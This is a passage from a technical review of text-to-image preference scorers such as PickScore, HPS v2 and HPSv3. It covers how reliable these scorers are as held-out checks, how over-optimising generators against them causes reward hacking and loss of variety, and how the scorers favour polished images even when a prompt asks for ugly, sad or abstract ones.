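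The data explain HPS v2's preferences better than PickScore's. If colour made no difference to people's choices in Pick-a-Pic, a scorer trained on those choices should rate muted and vivid images about equally, yet PickScore favours muted ones. But when Ma and colleagues used PickScore to choose a generator and then refine its images over several rounds, the results were oversaturated. A scorer's apparent preferences may depend on which images it is given.

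### The held-out scorer as a check

Developers who train a generator on one scorer often report its scores on another. In an early example, Wu and colleagues used HPS v2 to evaluate a version of Stable Diffusion that an earlier project had tuned with the first HPS. The first HPS would not have been a fair test because it had been used in the tuning. On HPS v2, the tuned version scored higher than the untuned one in all four prompt styles, including 27.80 against 27.26 for animation.

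Such a result makes it unlikely that the generator merely learned to exploit quirks of the scorer used in training. It can't rule out errors that both scorers share, which are most likely when the two have the same backbone or overlapping training data. For example, HPSv3 is a poor held-out scorer for a generator trained on PickScore, because 350,000 of HPSv3's training pairs come from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore.

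Experiments by Yuan and colleagues show how misleading the check can be. The team had the inpainting system BrushNet make 16 candidates for each prompt and used a scorer to pick the best and the worst. They then trained BrushNet to produce images like the best one more often and images like the worst less often. Finally, they scored the results with all nine scorers and had GPT-4 rate them out of 100. The table gives four of these ratings on BrushBench.

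| BrushNet trained on | PickScore | HPS v2 | HPSv3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 22.13 | 27.51 | 5.75 | 79.4 |
| PickScore | 22.25 | 27.32 | 5.75 | 82.7 |
| HPS v2 | 22.14 | 27.82 | 5.98 | 79.9 |

Checking a model trained on one scorer with a second scorer can lead to a different conclusion from GPT-4's rating. Training BrushNet on PickScore lowered its HPS v2 score but raised its GPT-4 rating by more than three points. Training it on HPS v2 clearly improved its HPSv3 score but hardly changed its GPT-4 rating. With more training data chosen by HPS v2, ratings from several held-out scorers kept rising while GPT-4's fell.

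All of this depends on GPT-4 being the better judge. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Follow-Your-Preference*, an earlier version of the work, that part of their analysis rests on this assumption. For the later paper, volunteers judged 500 pairs of images. GPT-4 agreed with them on 86% of the pairs, HPS v2 on 82%, and PickScore and the LAION predictor on 80% each. That supports the choice of GPT-4, but it beat HPS v2 by only 20 pairs. The table therefore shows that the automatic judges disagree, and only human votes on these versions of BrushNet could settle which judge is right.

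The same scorers agreed when the team trained FLUX.1 Fill instead of BrushNet. Training on HPS v2 raised FLUX.1 Fill's PickScore rating slightly more than training on PickScore did, and GPT-4's rating also rose. According to Yuan and colleagues, the results differed because BrushNet's images were already vivid and training on HPS v2 made them too vivid, while FLUX.1 Fill's were plain and benefited from more colour. If this is right, a held-out scorer that is reliable for one generator may be misleading for another.

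### What a small human comparison adds

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both held-out scorers and a blind human test. The training data had 1,250 pairs labelled by people and 3,750 labelled by a vision-language model. The paper compares a method that corrects for the vision-language model's systematic errors with one that treats its labels as true.

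For two generators on Pick-a-Pic data, the correction raised the average PickScore by 0.20 and 0.22, and the average HPSv3 score by 0.12 and 0.28. If these gaps are treated as differences in Bradley-Terry scores, the corrected version should win 53% to 57% of comparisons. About 20 people judged around 800 pairs. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected version 54.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.4% to 57.7%).

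Human voters confirmed that the gain was real but small. Their votes also showed that it came mainly from visual quality, which a single score can't reveal. The corrected version won 57.3% of the decided votes on visual quality. It won 53.4% of the decided votes on following the prompt, but that could be chance, and about half of all the votes on that question were ties.

The human test also found a difference that PickScore and HPSv3 did not detect. Pham and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on 5,000 human-labelled pairs. Both scorers rated the two about equally, with the new method slightly ahead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and slightly behind on the larger SDXL. People preferred the results of ordinary training in 54.0% of decided votes, just enough to exclude chance. ImageReward also scored ordinary training higher, but clearly so only on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

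In training, Pham and colleagues use the model's labels for every pair, then add a correction based on the difference between human and model labels where both exist. A lab can use the same arithmetic in evaluation to correct a large automatic comparison with a small set of human votes. Suppose a scorer rates a new generator's image higher in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In a random 400 of these pairs, the scorer rates it higher 71% of the time, but people choose it only 56% of the time. The corrected estimate is 70 + (56 − 71) = 55%.

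This removes the scorer's average error, even if every other scorer shares it, provided the lab chooses the 400 pairs at random and the voters resemble the people the lab wants to please. With 400 votes, the estimate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. That is enough to detect a 60–40 preference, but the lab would need more votes to be confident that its new generator is any better than the old one.

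## What happens when images are optimised to score highly?

Optimising images for a preference score usually improves them at first. If the optimisation continues, the score can keep rising while people like the images less. This over-optimisation starts sooner with some methods than others, because some can move a generator further from the kind of images the scorer learned from.

### How developers raise the score

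Best-of-n selection is the gentlest method because it can only return images that the generator would have made anyway.

Developers can use backpropagation to change the generator itself. Most scorers are neural networks, so a developer can calculate how a small change in any pixel would affect the score. The pixels depend on the generator's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so the developer can work backwards from the score through the pixels to calculate how to adjust each weight to raise the score.

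Generators build an image in a series of steps, often 25 or more, that each remove some of the noise. Backpropagating through every step takes a great deal of memory, so some methods backpropagate through only one or a few. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, uses a single late step chosen at random. DRaFT, also from 2023, uses the last few steps. It also leaves the original weights unchanged and uses LoRA to train a small set of additional ones. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) used DRaFT with only the last step because training was most stable that way.

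Reinforcement learning needs only the score, not its response to each pixel. It therefore also works with scorers that a developer can query but not inspect, such as commercial vision-language models. DDPO, from 2023, treats each noise-removing step as a decision and makes the decisions that led to high-scoring images more likely. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, adapt group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, for example 8 or 24, and each image gets an advantage:

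advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the steps that produced images with a positive advantage more likely and the steps that produced the others less likely. Newer generators normally turn the same starting noise into the same image, so both methods add randomness to the steps to produce a varied group of images.

It isn't settled whether backpropagation or reinforcement learning is more prone to reward hacking. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier team's suspicion that backpropagation is, because it has direct access to the scorer's gradient. But their own experiments used reinforcement learning, and reward hacking occurred there too.

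### How much of a higher score is real

Suppose the quality of a generator's images (how much people would like them) and their scores both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.5. The highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The expected quality of that image is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 89% of the generator's output.

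The rest of the high score is error. Measured in standard deviations, the score in this example is 0.5 × quality + 0.87 × error. The selected image has an average quality of 1.25 and an average error of 2.17, so quality adds about 0.6 to its score and error adds about 1.9. Three quarters of the gain in score therefore comes from the scorer overrating the image. With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the score gain rises to about 3.2 and the quality gain to 1.6.

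In this model, more selection always improves quality, but by less than the score indicates. Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes, which can happen once the search leaves the images the scorer was trained on. Suppose an image's vividness is v standard deviations above the generator's average, and this changes people's liking for it by v − v²/10. Among ordinary images, with v between −2 and 2, people always prefer the more vivid one. A scorer trained on those images could fit people's choices well with the rule score = v.

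| Vividness | Score | People's liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average image) | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 (most vivid of 100) | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | −7.5 |

A developer selecting from generated candidates would almost never find an image with a vividness of 10, however many they generated. Training the generator can make such images normal. No annotator judged one, so nothing in the scorer's training data contradicts the straight line. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in language models.

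### Gains that people noticed

In the best-of-100 test by Kirstain and colleagues, the selected images had a 71.4% win rate over ordinary outputs, which showed that people notice the gains from selection. Training can also produce noticeable gains. Xu and colleagues used ReFL to train Stable Diffusion to score higher on ImageReward, and people preferred the results to those of methods that use scores only to select or weight training examples.

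Both results date from 2023, when generators still made many obvious mistakes. Training against a scorer that can detect such mistakes improves images for a while. The failures below come mostly from longer training, often of better generators.

### Rising scores and worse images

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards and tracked eight automatic measures. When HPS v2 was the reward, its own score and the aesthetic predictor's score rose. But the images showed the requested objects less accurately, as measured by an object detector, and matched their prompts less well, as measured by a vision-language model. PickScore and UnifiedReward did not improve consistently. Shortly after step 1,200, the measures began to collapse.

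The images from this run had vivid backgrounds and unnaturally strong colours. Training on the object detector instead produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower HPS v2 and aesthetic scores. Structural defects appeared with every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

The effect of training with HPS v2 also depended on the generator. On a benchmark where GPT-4o rates images, the training raised the realism rating of the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered that of the seven-billion-parameter version from 0.55 to 0.47. Ratings of aesthetic quality rose for both. The smaller model probably had more faults that HPS v2 could help correct.

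Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to find out why the defects remained after training. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had a visible defect. A scorer received one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
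| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

With 202 pairs, accuracy can vary by about seven percentage points in either direction by chance. HPS v2 is therefore indistinguishable from guessing on this test, while the aesthetic predictor scores the defective image higher more often than expected by chance. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS v2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the defective one 0.290. Training a generator on such a scorer does not discourage defects and may encourage them.

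ImageReward did better, perhaps because its annotators were told to mark down errors such as malformed bodies. But a rare set of human judgments shows that it was still not a safe training target. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train several versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Some versions learned from a single scorer, one from four scorers together, and another from PickScore combined with a checklist written for each prompt. People then cast 1,899 votes comparing the PickScore-and-checklist version with each of the others.

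All the comparisons include the combined version, so the Bradley-Terry model can use them to estimate how each version would do against the untrained generator. People preferred the combined version to the untrained generator 55.9% of the time and to the ImageReward version 95.5% of the time. The odds of beating the combined version are therefore 0.441/0.559 = 0.79 for the untrained generator and 0.045/0.955 = 0.047 for the ImageReward version. The ImageReward version's estimated chance of beating the untrained generator is 0.047/(0.047 + 0.79), or about 6%. The last column shows how often the vision-language model Gemini 3 Flash preferred each version to the untrained generator in direct comparisons.

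| Training reward | People preferring the combined version | Estimated chance of beating the untrained generator | Gemini's direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 56.2% | 50% | 52.2% |
| HPSv3 | 63.0% | 43% | 32.9% |
| Four scorers together | 70.2% | 35% | 38.2% |
| ImageReward | 95.5% | 6% | 32.8% |

Each row is based on roughly 300 votes, so most of these estimates could be off by about eight points. Even so, training on ImageReward clearly made the generator worse, while training on PickScore made little difference. Gemini's judgments correctly placed the ImageReward version below the original but greatly understated the gap.

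After 1,000 steps of the HPSv3 run, the generator's average HPSv3 score had risen by 33%, but the share of requested details that appeared in its images had fallen by about 14%. Results differ between generators. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a different open generator, on PickScore alone, Gemini preferred the trained version to the original 60.8% of the time.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

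In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw an even faster collapse when they trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using HPS v2 as the reward. Around step 160, the images became severely over-saturated while the score was still rising. With UnifiedReward instead, the images drifted more gradually toward an unnaturally dark style.

Wang and colleagues blame the division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three images for the same prompt score 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302. Their mean is 0.301 and their standard deviation is 0.00082, so their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Three images that score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 get the same advantages. The generator therefore learns as much from a gap of 0.001 as from a gap of 0.1.

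On HPS v2's scale, a gap of 0.001 indicates almost no difference in preference. If the usual multiplier of 100 applies, the gap becomes 0.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that 52.5% of people would choose the higher-scoring image. A slight bias in the scorer can outweigh such a gap. If the scorer adds 0.003 to the lowest-scoring of the three images because its colours are stronger, that image's score rises to 0.303 and its advantage changes from −1.22 to 1.22. When this happens in thousands of groups, the generator learns to produce stronger colours.

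Whether a small spread is harmful depends on how large the real differences in quality are compared with the scorer's errors. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would make the spread 1,000 times larger but leave the advantages unchanged. This may be why the raw spread poorly predicts which scorers cause harm. In training runs by Kao and colleagues, PickScore's scores varied very little and HPSv3's varied much more, yet HPSv3 was the more harmful reward in the experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

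The problem should also get worse as training proceeds. Once a generator makes few obvious mistakes, the images in a group become more alike in quality, and the scorer's errors account for more of the remaining differences in score. The formula does not reduce the training signal when this happens.

Training FLUX.1-dev with HPS v2 made it worse at following prompts, even though its scores rose on two scorers not used in training. Its average PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, and its ImageReward score rose from 1.27 to 1.34. But on UniGenBench, a benchmark where the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images follow their prompts, its overall result fell from 61.3 to 58.8, and its result for following a requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2.

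### Loss of variety

Training on a score can also make a generator's images more alike. Jena and colleagues used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore, then generated six images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The original generator had varied the pose and background, but the trained one produced nearly the same picture each time.

This collapse would happen even with a perfect scorer. Suppose three images for a prompt score 8.0, 7.9 and 7.8. A generator that makes all three equally often has an average score of 7.9, while one that makes only the first has an average of 8.0. Maximising the average score therefore means making only the top image, even though 48% of people would prefer the second. Jena and colleagues prove this result in general. They conclude that better scorers cannot prevent the collapse and that training needs an additional constraint.

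They call this loss of variety reward hacking, but it can happen even if the scorer makes no errors. The proof also doesn't imply that the remaining image must be ugly. Over-saturated colours and extra limbs depend on the scorer's errors, so a better scorer would help with those.

Ordinary pairwise tests are bad at detecting a loss of variety because each voter sees only one image per generator, and a single image of an astronaut may look excellent. Voters need to see several images for the same prompt side by side to notice the problem.

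### Stopping early

The simplest defence is to stop training before the images get worse. The score often keeps rising after that point, so it can't show when to stop. A step count from another project doesn't help much either, since training on HPS v2 failed near step 160 for FLUX.1-dev but after step 1,200 for Janus-Pro.

A person or a model has to inspect the images to catch damage caused by optimising for a scorer. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for this, giving it a description of what early damage from each scorer looks like. If GPT-4o detects damage, training returns to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the generator) and continues without the scorer responsible. On 200 test samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time. Each check costs $0.015, and the checks make up about 0.4% of the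 training cost.

The same paper contains indirect human evidence on early stopping. Annotators preferred the team's own method to the untrained generator in 76.3% of comparisons, and to the best checkpoint of a version trained on HPS in 74.2%. This suggests that the HPS version was about as good as the untrained generator, so choosing a good checkpoint avoided serious harm, but training on HPS brought little benefit.

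### Staying close to the original generator

The usual penalty for drifting from the original generator limits both the loss of variety and the exploitation of errors. Jena and colleagues write it as λ times the KL divergence between the trained generator and the original. In theory, the best generator under this penalty makes each image with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / λ).

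Suppose the original generator makes the three images that score 8.0, 7.9 and 7.8 equally often. With λ = 1, the trained generator makes them 37%, 33% and 30% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A smaller λ gives a higher average score and less variety, and at λ = 0 the generator makes only the first image.

λ is hard to choose. Jena and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 50. Stable Diffusion XL produced good images at 10, but the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1, and its training broke down at values like 10. Each attempt took 32 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor, so trying all eight values for two generators and two scorers takes 1,024 hours. The comparison of these penalties used scorers and statistical measures of variety, with no human votes.

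A weak penalty is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 with a penalty weight of 0.01. After 500 steps, the model added an unrequested person to the image it generated from a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, and the image still received a high HPSv3 score.

Adjusting the generator after training takes less computation. With DRaFT, the developer can add only part of the learned change to the original weights, for example half, and try other proportions without retraining. Jena and colleagues propose using the original generator for the early steps of each image and gradually switching to the trained one. They found that the early steps largely determine the overall composition and the later ones add detail, so the gradual switch keeps the original's variety and the trained model's finish.

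Thirty-six participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing this method with plain DRaFT, and they preferred this method for both variety and quality. They did not compare it with the KL penalty or with partial weights, so the evidence for its advantage over those comes only from automatic measures.

### Several scorers at once

Combining scorers helps when they make different errors. If one scorer overrates vivid images and another overrates muted ones, the two biases can cancel out. Combining them doesn't correct errors they share, such as failing to penalise a sixth finger.

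The results fit this reasoning. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS v2 with the object detector, the measures improved more steadily, but the images still had unnatural colours and structural defects. Wang and colleagues added CLIP to HPS v2 and saw less over-saturation, but some remained. Neither team asked people to compare the results. In the human votes on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the version trained on four scorers did worse than the versions trained on PickScore or HPSv3 alone, possibly because one of the four was ImageReward.

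In inpainting experiments by Yuan and colleagues, training with an ensemble of scorers worked almost as well as training with the best single scorer for each system, as judged by GPT-4. For BrushNet, the best single scorer was PickScore, with a rating of 82.7, and the ensemble reached 82.2. For FLUX.1 Fill, the best was HPS v2, with 84.7, and the ensemble reached 84.6. Using the ensemble therefore avoided the need to know in advance which scorer suited which system. The training method probably helped, because it used only images the original system had made, which limits how far the search can go. Yuan and colleagues still found some reward hacking and went on to develop a calibrated version. They report that people preferred their final models to earlier inpainting systems, but this doesn't show how much the ensemble contributed.

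Scorers also differ in scale when their scores are added. If one scorer's results vary by 1 point within a group and another's by 0.1, the first largely determines the sum. GDPO, a method from 2026, divides each scorer's results by their own spread before adding them. Ban and colleagues used it to combine PickScore with their checklist, but it beat a simple weighted sum in only 51.3% of comparisons judged by Gemini.

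### Comparing images in pairs

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A group of eight requires 28 comparisons. In their timing test, computing rewards this way took seven seconds per training step instead of three.

Win rates do not remove this amplification, because Pref-GRPO also divides them by their standard deviation. If the images that scored 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 are ranked in the same order, their win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the advantages are again −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

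Win rates limit the influence of an outlier. Suppose seven of eight images score very close to 0.300, while a garish one scores 0.310. Under the ordinary formula, the garish image has an advantage of about 2.6. With win rates and a clear ranking of all eight, the top image's advantage is 1.53, however large its lead. The generator therefore gains less from producing an occasional extreme image.

The same team tested the effect of win rates separately from that of the new judge. FLUX.1-dev scored 63.6 on UniGenBench when trained on UnifiedReward's scores and 64.3 when trained on win rates calculated from those scores. It scored 69.5 when the vision-language model made the comparisons, so most of the gain on the benchmark came from the change of judge. Wang and colleagues found, by their own inspection, that win rates alone did reduce the drift toward dark images.

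They also reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, and the benchmark score fell only to 67.9. This suggests that careless mistakes in the comparisons do little harm, but it doesn't address reward hacking, which exploits consistent errors. People only helped check the benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 test items. They did not compare the trained generators' images.

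### A defect detector

Because the usual scorers missed structural defects, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, a separate reward for avoiding them. The reward is the probability that a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unintended defects. The team left the model untrained and used an automatic procedure, with about 200 labelled images, to rewrite the question repeatedly until the answers separated clean images from defective ones.

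ArtifactReward had an accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward. Hong and colleagues do not say whether those pairs were separate from the images they used to refine the question, so ArtifactReward may be less accurate on new images.

Adding the detector to HPS v2 in training raised the realism score of the larger Janus-Pro from 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.55 for the untrained generator. The aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less extreme. Realism also improved when the detector was combined with each of the other rewards tested. But only other models, including GPT-4o, judged these results. A generator trained with the detector as a reward could learn to make defects that the detector misses, and people would have to inspect the images to rule this out.

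### Written rubrics

Written criteria make it harder for a generator to compensate for a missing object with attractive lighting. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on their weighted yes-or-no criteria, using a vision-language model to answer 20 questions about each image. Before this training, the generator scored 61.0 for short prompts on UniGenBench++, a later version of UniGenBench. Training it to score highly on HPSv3 lowered this to 58.8, while training it on criteria learned from HPSv3's data raised it to 62.7.

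Thirty annotators also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. One image came from the untrained generator, and the others came from versions trained on an ordinary scorer, an earlier set of rules and the new criteria. Annotators chose the image from the version trained on the new criteria 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The reported margin of error of about four points treats all 600 choices as independent. Because there were only 20 prompts, using different ones could change the result by more than that.

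Ban and colleagues use a separate checklist for each prompt. A language model breaks the prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and records which ones depend on others. If an image contains no cat, for example, any question about the cat's colour automatically counts as "no". When the team ignored these dependencies, the resulting generator won 45.8% of comparisons with the full method, judged by Gemini.

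A checklist alone did not improve the look of the images. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised the share of requested details that appeared by 6.8% but lowered the average PickScore by 2.5%. Combining it with PickScore raised the share of details by 10.5% and the average PickScore by 3.5%. Replacing PickScore with a checklist of aesthetic questions gave slightly worse results and took about ten times as much computation, so a preference scorer is still useful in the reward.

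People confirmed that the combination was better than the alternatives, but its win rate over the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was a modest 55.9%. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points when Arena trained it on preference and rubric rewards together. This is stronger evidence because it comes from votes on a public leaderboard.

### Separate targets for each prompt

Ba and colleagues argue that reward hacking arises partly because prompts differ in the scores their images can reach, while ordinary training pushes all images toward the same high target. However, a constant target in the loss they describe does not change the direction of training. The practical problem is that training has no signal for when an image already scores as high as a good image for that prompt would.

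Their method sets such a limit. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and four scorers rate them. The team keeps an image unless another image scores at least as high with all four scorers and higher with at least one. Training then moves the scores of new images toward those of the images kept for the same prompt. Because the generator made the target images itself, it can reach these scores without producing strange new kinds of pictures.

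In a later stage, the method drops the scorers that GPT-4o flagged as causing damage and uses the remaining two to set higher targets from newly generated images. The team had developed both of these scorers earlier, and classed them as reliable partly because they were accurate on its own dataset.

After training, 17.1% of images scored higher than the original generator's on all four scorers, and 2.4% scored lower on all four. Ten annotators compared images for prompts from a set of 300 and preferred the new method to each of seven alternatives, with win rates from 61.3% to 79.6%. All these percentages match whole numbers of wins out of 93, such as 71 for the 76.3% against the original generator, so each comparison may rest on 93 judgments. If so, the margin of error is about nine or ten points. The lead over the original generator would still be clear, but the 61.3% against a version trained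 on one of the team's own scorers would be barely distinguishable from a tie.

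## Do the scorers accept images that are meant to be ugly, sad or abstract?

People sometimes want an image that most people would find unattractive, such as a grim picture of a polluted river for a charity or a blurred, badly exposed photograph for an album cover. A preference scorer receives the prompt, so it could account for such a request, but it is trained on pairs from which people mostly picked the better-looking image. A single score can't reflect both the request and general taste when the two conflict.

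### Requests for unattractive images

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this conflict. They had a vision-language model rewrite 300 MS-COCO captions of everyday scenes to ask for qualities that usually count as faults, such as blur, clashing colours, gloomy lighting or a chaotic composition. Most of the wording came from VisionReward's labelling guidelines, which describe what deserves a bad rating. Ten generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewrite.

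Each scorer rated both images against the rewritten caption. The vision-language model that had rewritten the captions also judged which image fitted better, and a scorer was right if it gave that image the higher score.

| Model | Human judgments it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 96.5% |
| CLIP | None | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | General-purpose model | 85.3% |
| PickScore | App users judging their own prompts | 85.1% |
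| HPS | Discord users judging their own prompts | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Annotators told to put fidelity and harmlessness first | 76.2% |
| MPS | Annotators judging four criteria | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 (a later release of HPS v2) | For HPS v2, contractors told to put looks first | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Annotators told to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics | 38.1% |

HPSv3, which leads on three of the four ordinary test sets, did worse than random guessing here. For a prompt that asked for poor lighting, heavy noise and little background detail, it scored the requested image 0.17 and the ordinary one 11.56.

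BLIP and CLIP usually identified the requested image without any preference training, so the scorers' errors can't be explained by the rewritten captions being too complicated to understand. ImageReward started from BLIP and is 20 points less accurate than it. The first HPS started from a CLIP model of the same size as the one tested and is 8 points less accurate than that one. Preference training therefore seems to have made these networks worse at recognising what the user asked for, at least when the request was for something unattractive. The comparison is less direct for HPSv3, because Guo and colleagues list no result for its backbone, Qwen2-VL.

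The annotators' instructions may explain part of the ranking. PickScore and HPS, which learned from people judging their own prompts, did best among the preference scorers. HPS v2's annotators were told to put looks first, so a scorer that learned that rule well would fail the test. The datasets also differ in size, age and generators, so the ranking alone can't prove that the instructions are responsible. However, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that instruction wording measurably affects annotators' bias toward attractive faces.

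The exact percentages deserve some caution. Eighteen people checked the vision-language model's labels, but on only 40 images. Agreement beyond chance was good, with a kappa of 0.80 out of 1. PickScore's 85.1% is not much of a failure, since GPT-5-Chat matched the labels only about as often. GPT-5-Chat's result is partly due to Guo and colleagues counting its ties as votes for the ordinary image.

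The test is also unbalanced. Guo and colleagues' F1 scores (another accuracy measure) for CLIP imply that the unattractive image was the right answer in at least 90% of pairs. A scorer that always favoured the uglier image would be right at least that often without using the caption. BLIP's two figures don't fit that share, so one may be a misprint, but CLIP's result supports the same conclusion. A stricter test would score each pair with both captions and give credit only when the scorer's choice changes with the caption.

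Finally, the captions are unlike anything in the scorers' training data, since few users ask for a fire hydrant with warped shapes in deep shadow. The captions also combine faults at random rather than by an artist's deliberate choice.

### Generators trained on the scores

Guo and colleagues also tested whether generators trained on these scores still produce unattractive images on request. One was DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained with DanceGRPO on HPS v2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, the image it made from the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than the image made from the original caption did.

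HPSv3 scores, used here to measure conventional polish, show a similar pattern. When the caption asked for faults, the average score fell by 3.2 points for FLUX.1-dev but by only 1.1 for DanceFlux. It fell by 9.4 for Nano Banana, a Google generator known for following prompts closely.

Training on PickScore had a milder effect. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reduced the fall from 5.2 points to 2.8, so the images stayed more polished than requested. But the vision-language model's count of successes was not significantly lower than for the untrained version. An image counted as a success if it had even a slight advantage over the ordinary image, so it could succeed while only partly giving users what they asked for.

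### Angry and sad faces

In the test with rewritten captions, two images could differ in many ways. To isolate emotion, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and used an image editor to make the faces sad, angry or fearful, aiming to leave everything else unchanged. They then gave each scorer a prompt describing the negative emotion and checked whether the matching face got the higher score.

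| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPS v2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher than the angry one 81% of the time. In one example on the conference poster by Guo and colleagues, the happy version of a face scored 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the fearful one 10.6. If we ignore HPSv3's uncertainty estimates, the 3.2-point gap between the happy and angry versions amounts to a prediction that 96% of people would choose the happy one.

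This is stronger evidence than the first test gave because the requests are ordinary. Illustrators, filmmakers and advertisers often need angry and frightened faces, and an angry face is not a technical defect.

The same pattern appeared in generated faces. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts with a gap for one of four emotions, then used BLIP to rate how clearly each face showed the requested emotion. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.51 for anger and 0.50 for happiness, while DanceFlux scored 0.27 and 0.61. Yet HPS v2, a close relative of the scorer used to train DanceFlux, was right about angry faces 70% of the time. One possible reason is that few training prompts ask for anger, so DanceFlux mostly learned to make pleasant images, which score well, whatever the prompt.

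### Photographs and paintings

Generated images might be poor examples of deliberate ugliness, so Guo and colleagues turned to real photographs from AVA, a collection of competition photographs that also supplied most of the LAION predictor's training data. Language models picked out 2,928 pictures with intentional blur, extreme exposure and similar effects, and wrote two captions for each, one that described the effect and one that left it out. A generator made a clean image from the caption without the effect, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean image against the caption with the effect.

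The clean image scored 5.9 points higher on average, although it lacked the effect the caption asked for. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs with the look of degraded film. Part of these gaps may be unrelated to the effects, because each pair compares a photograph with a generated image. Running the same comparison on conventional photographs would show how much HPSv3 favours generated images in general.

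The results for paintings are harder to interpret. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while polished generated images typically get 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset averaged 5.86, which would put them tenth among the 12 entries on HPSv3's leaderboard of August 2025. Some clearly composed works scored below zero.

BLIP, again used as a control, gave the paintings and their captions an average match of 0.996, which dropped to 0.086 when the captions were shuffled, so the subjects were recognisable. But the leaderboard uses different prompts, and HPSv3's training makes scores comparable only within a prompt. It would be fairer to generate new images from the paintings' captions and score them alongside the originals.

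Even then, a low score wouldn't necessarily be an error. If HPSv3's annotators had seen *The Scream* next to a glossy generated picture of a screaming figure, many might have picked the glossy one. LAPIS includes people's ratings of its paintings, so researchers could check whether the works HPSv3 scores lowest are also the ones people rated lowest.

### The LAION predictor and museum art

The LAION aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so it can't account for a request for an ugly, sad or abstract image. Taylor and colleagues audited it on about 330,000 artworks, 249,351 from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York (the Met) and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia. They focused particularly on scores of 6.5 or higher, a common cutoff for high-quality images in computer vision research.

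Only 177 of the Met's images reached that score. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of them. None of the 177 came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian departments.

| Met department | Images | Median score | Scoring 6 or higher | Scoring 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
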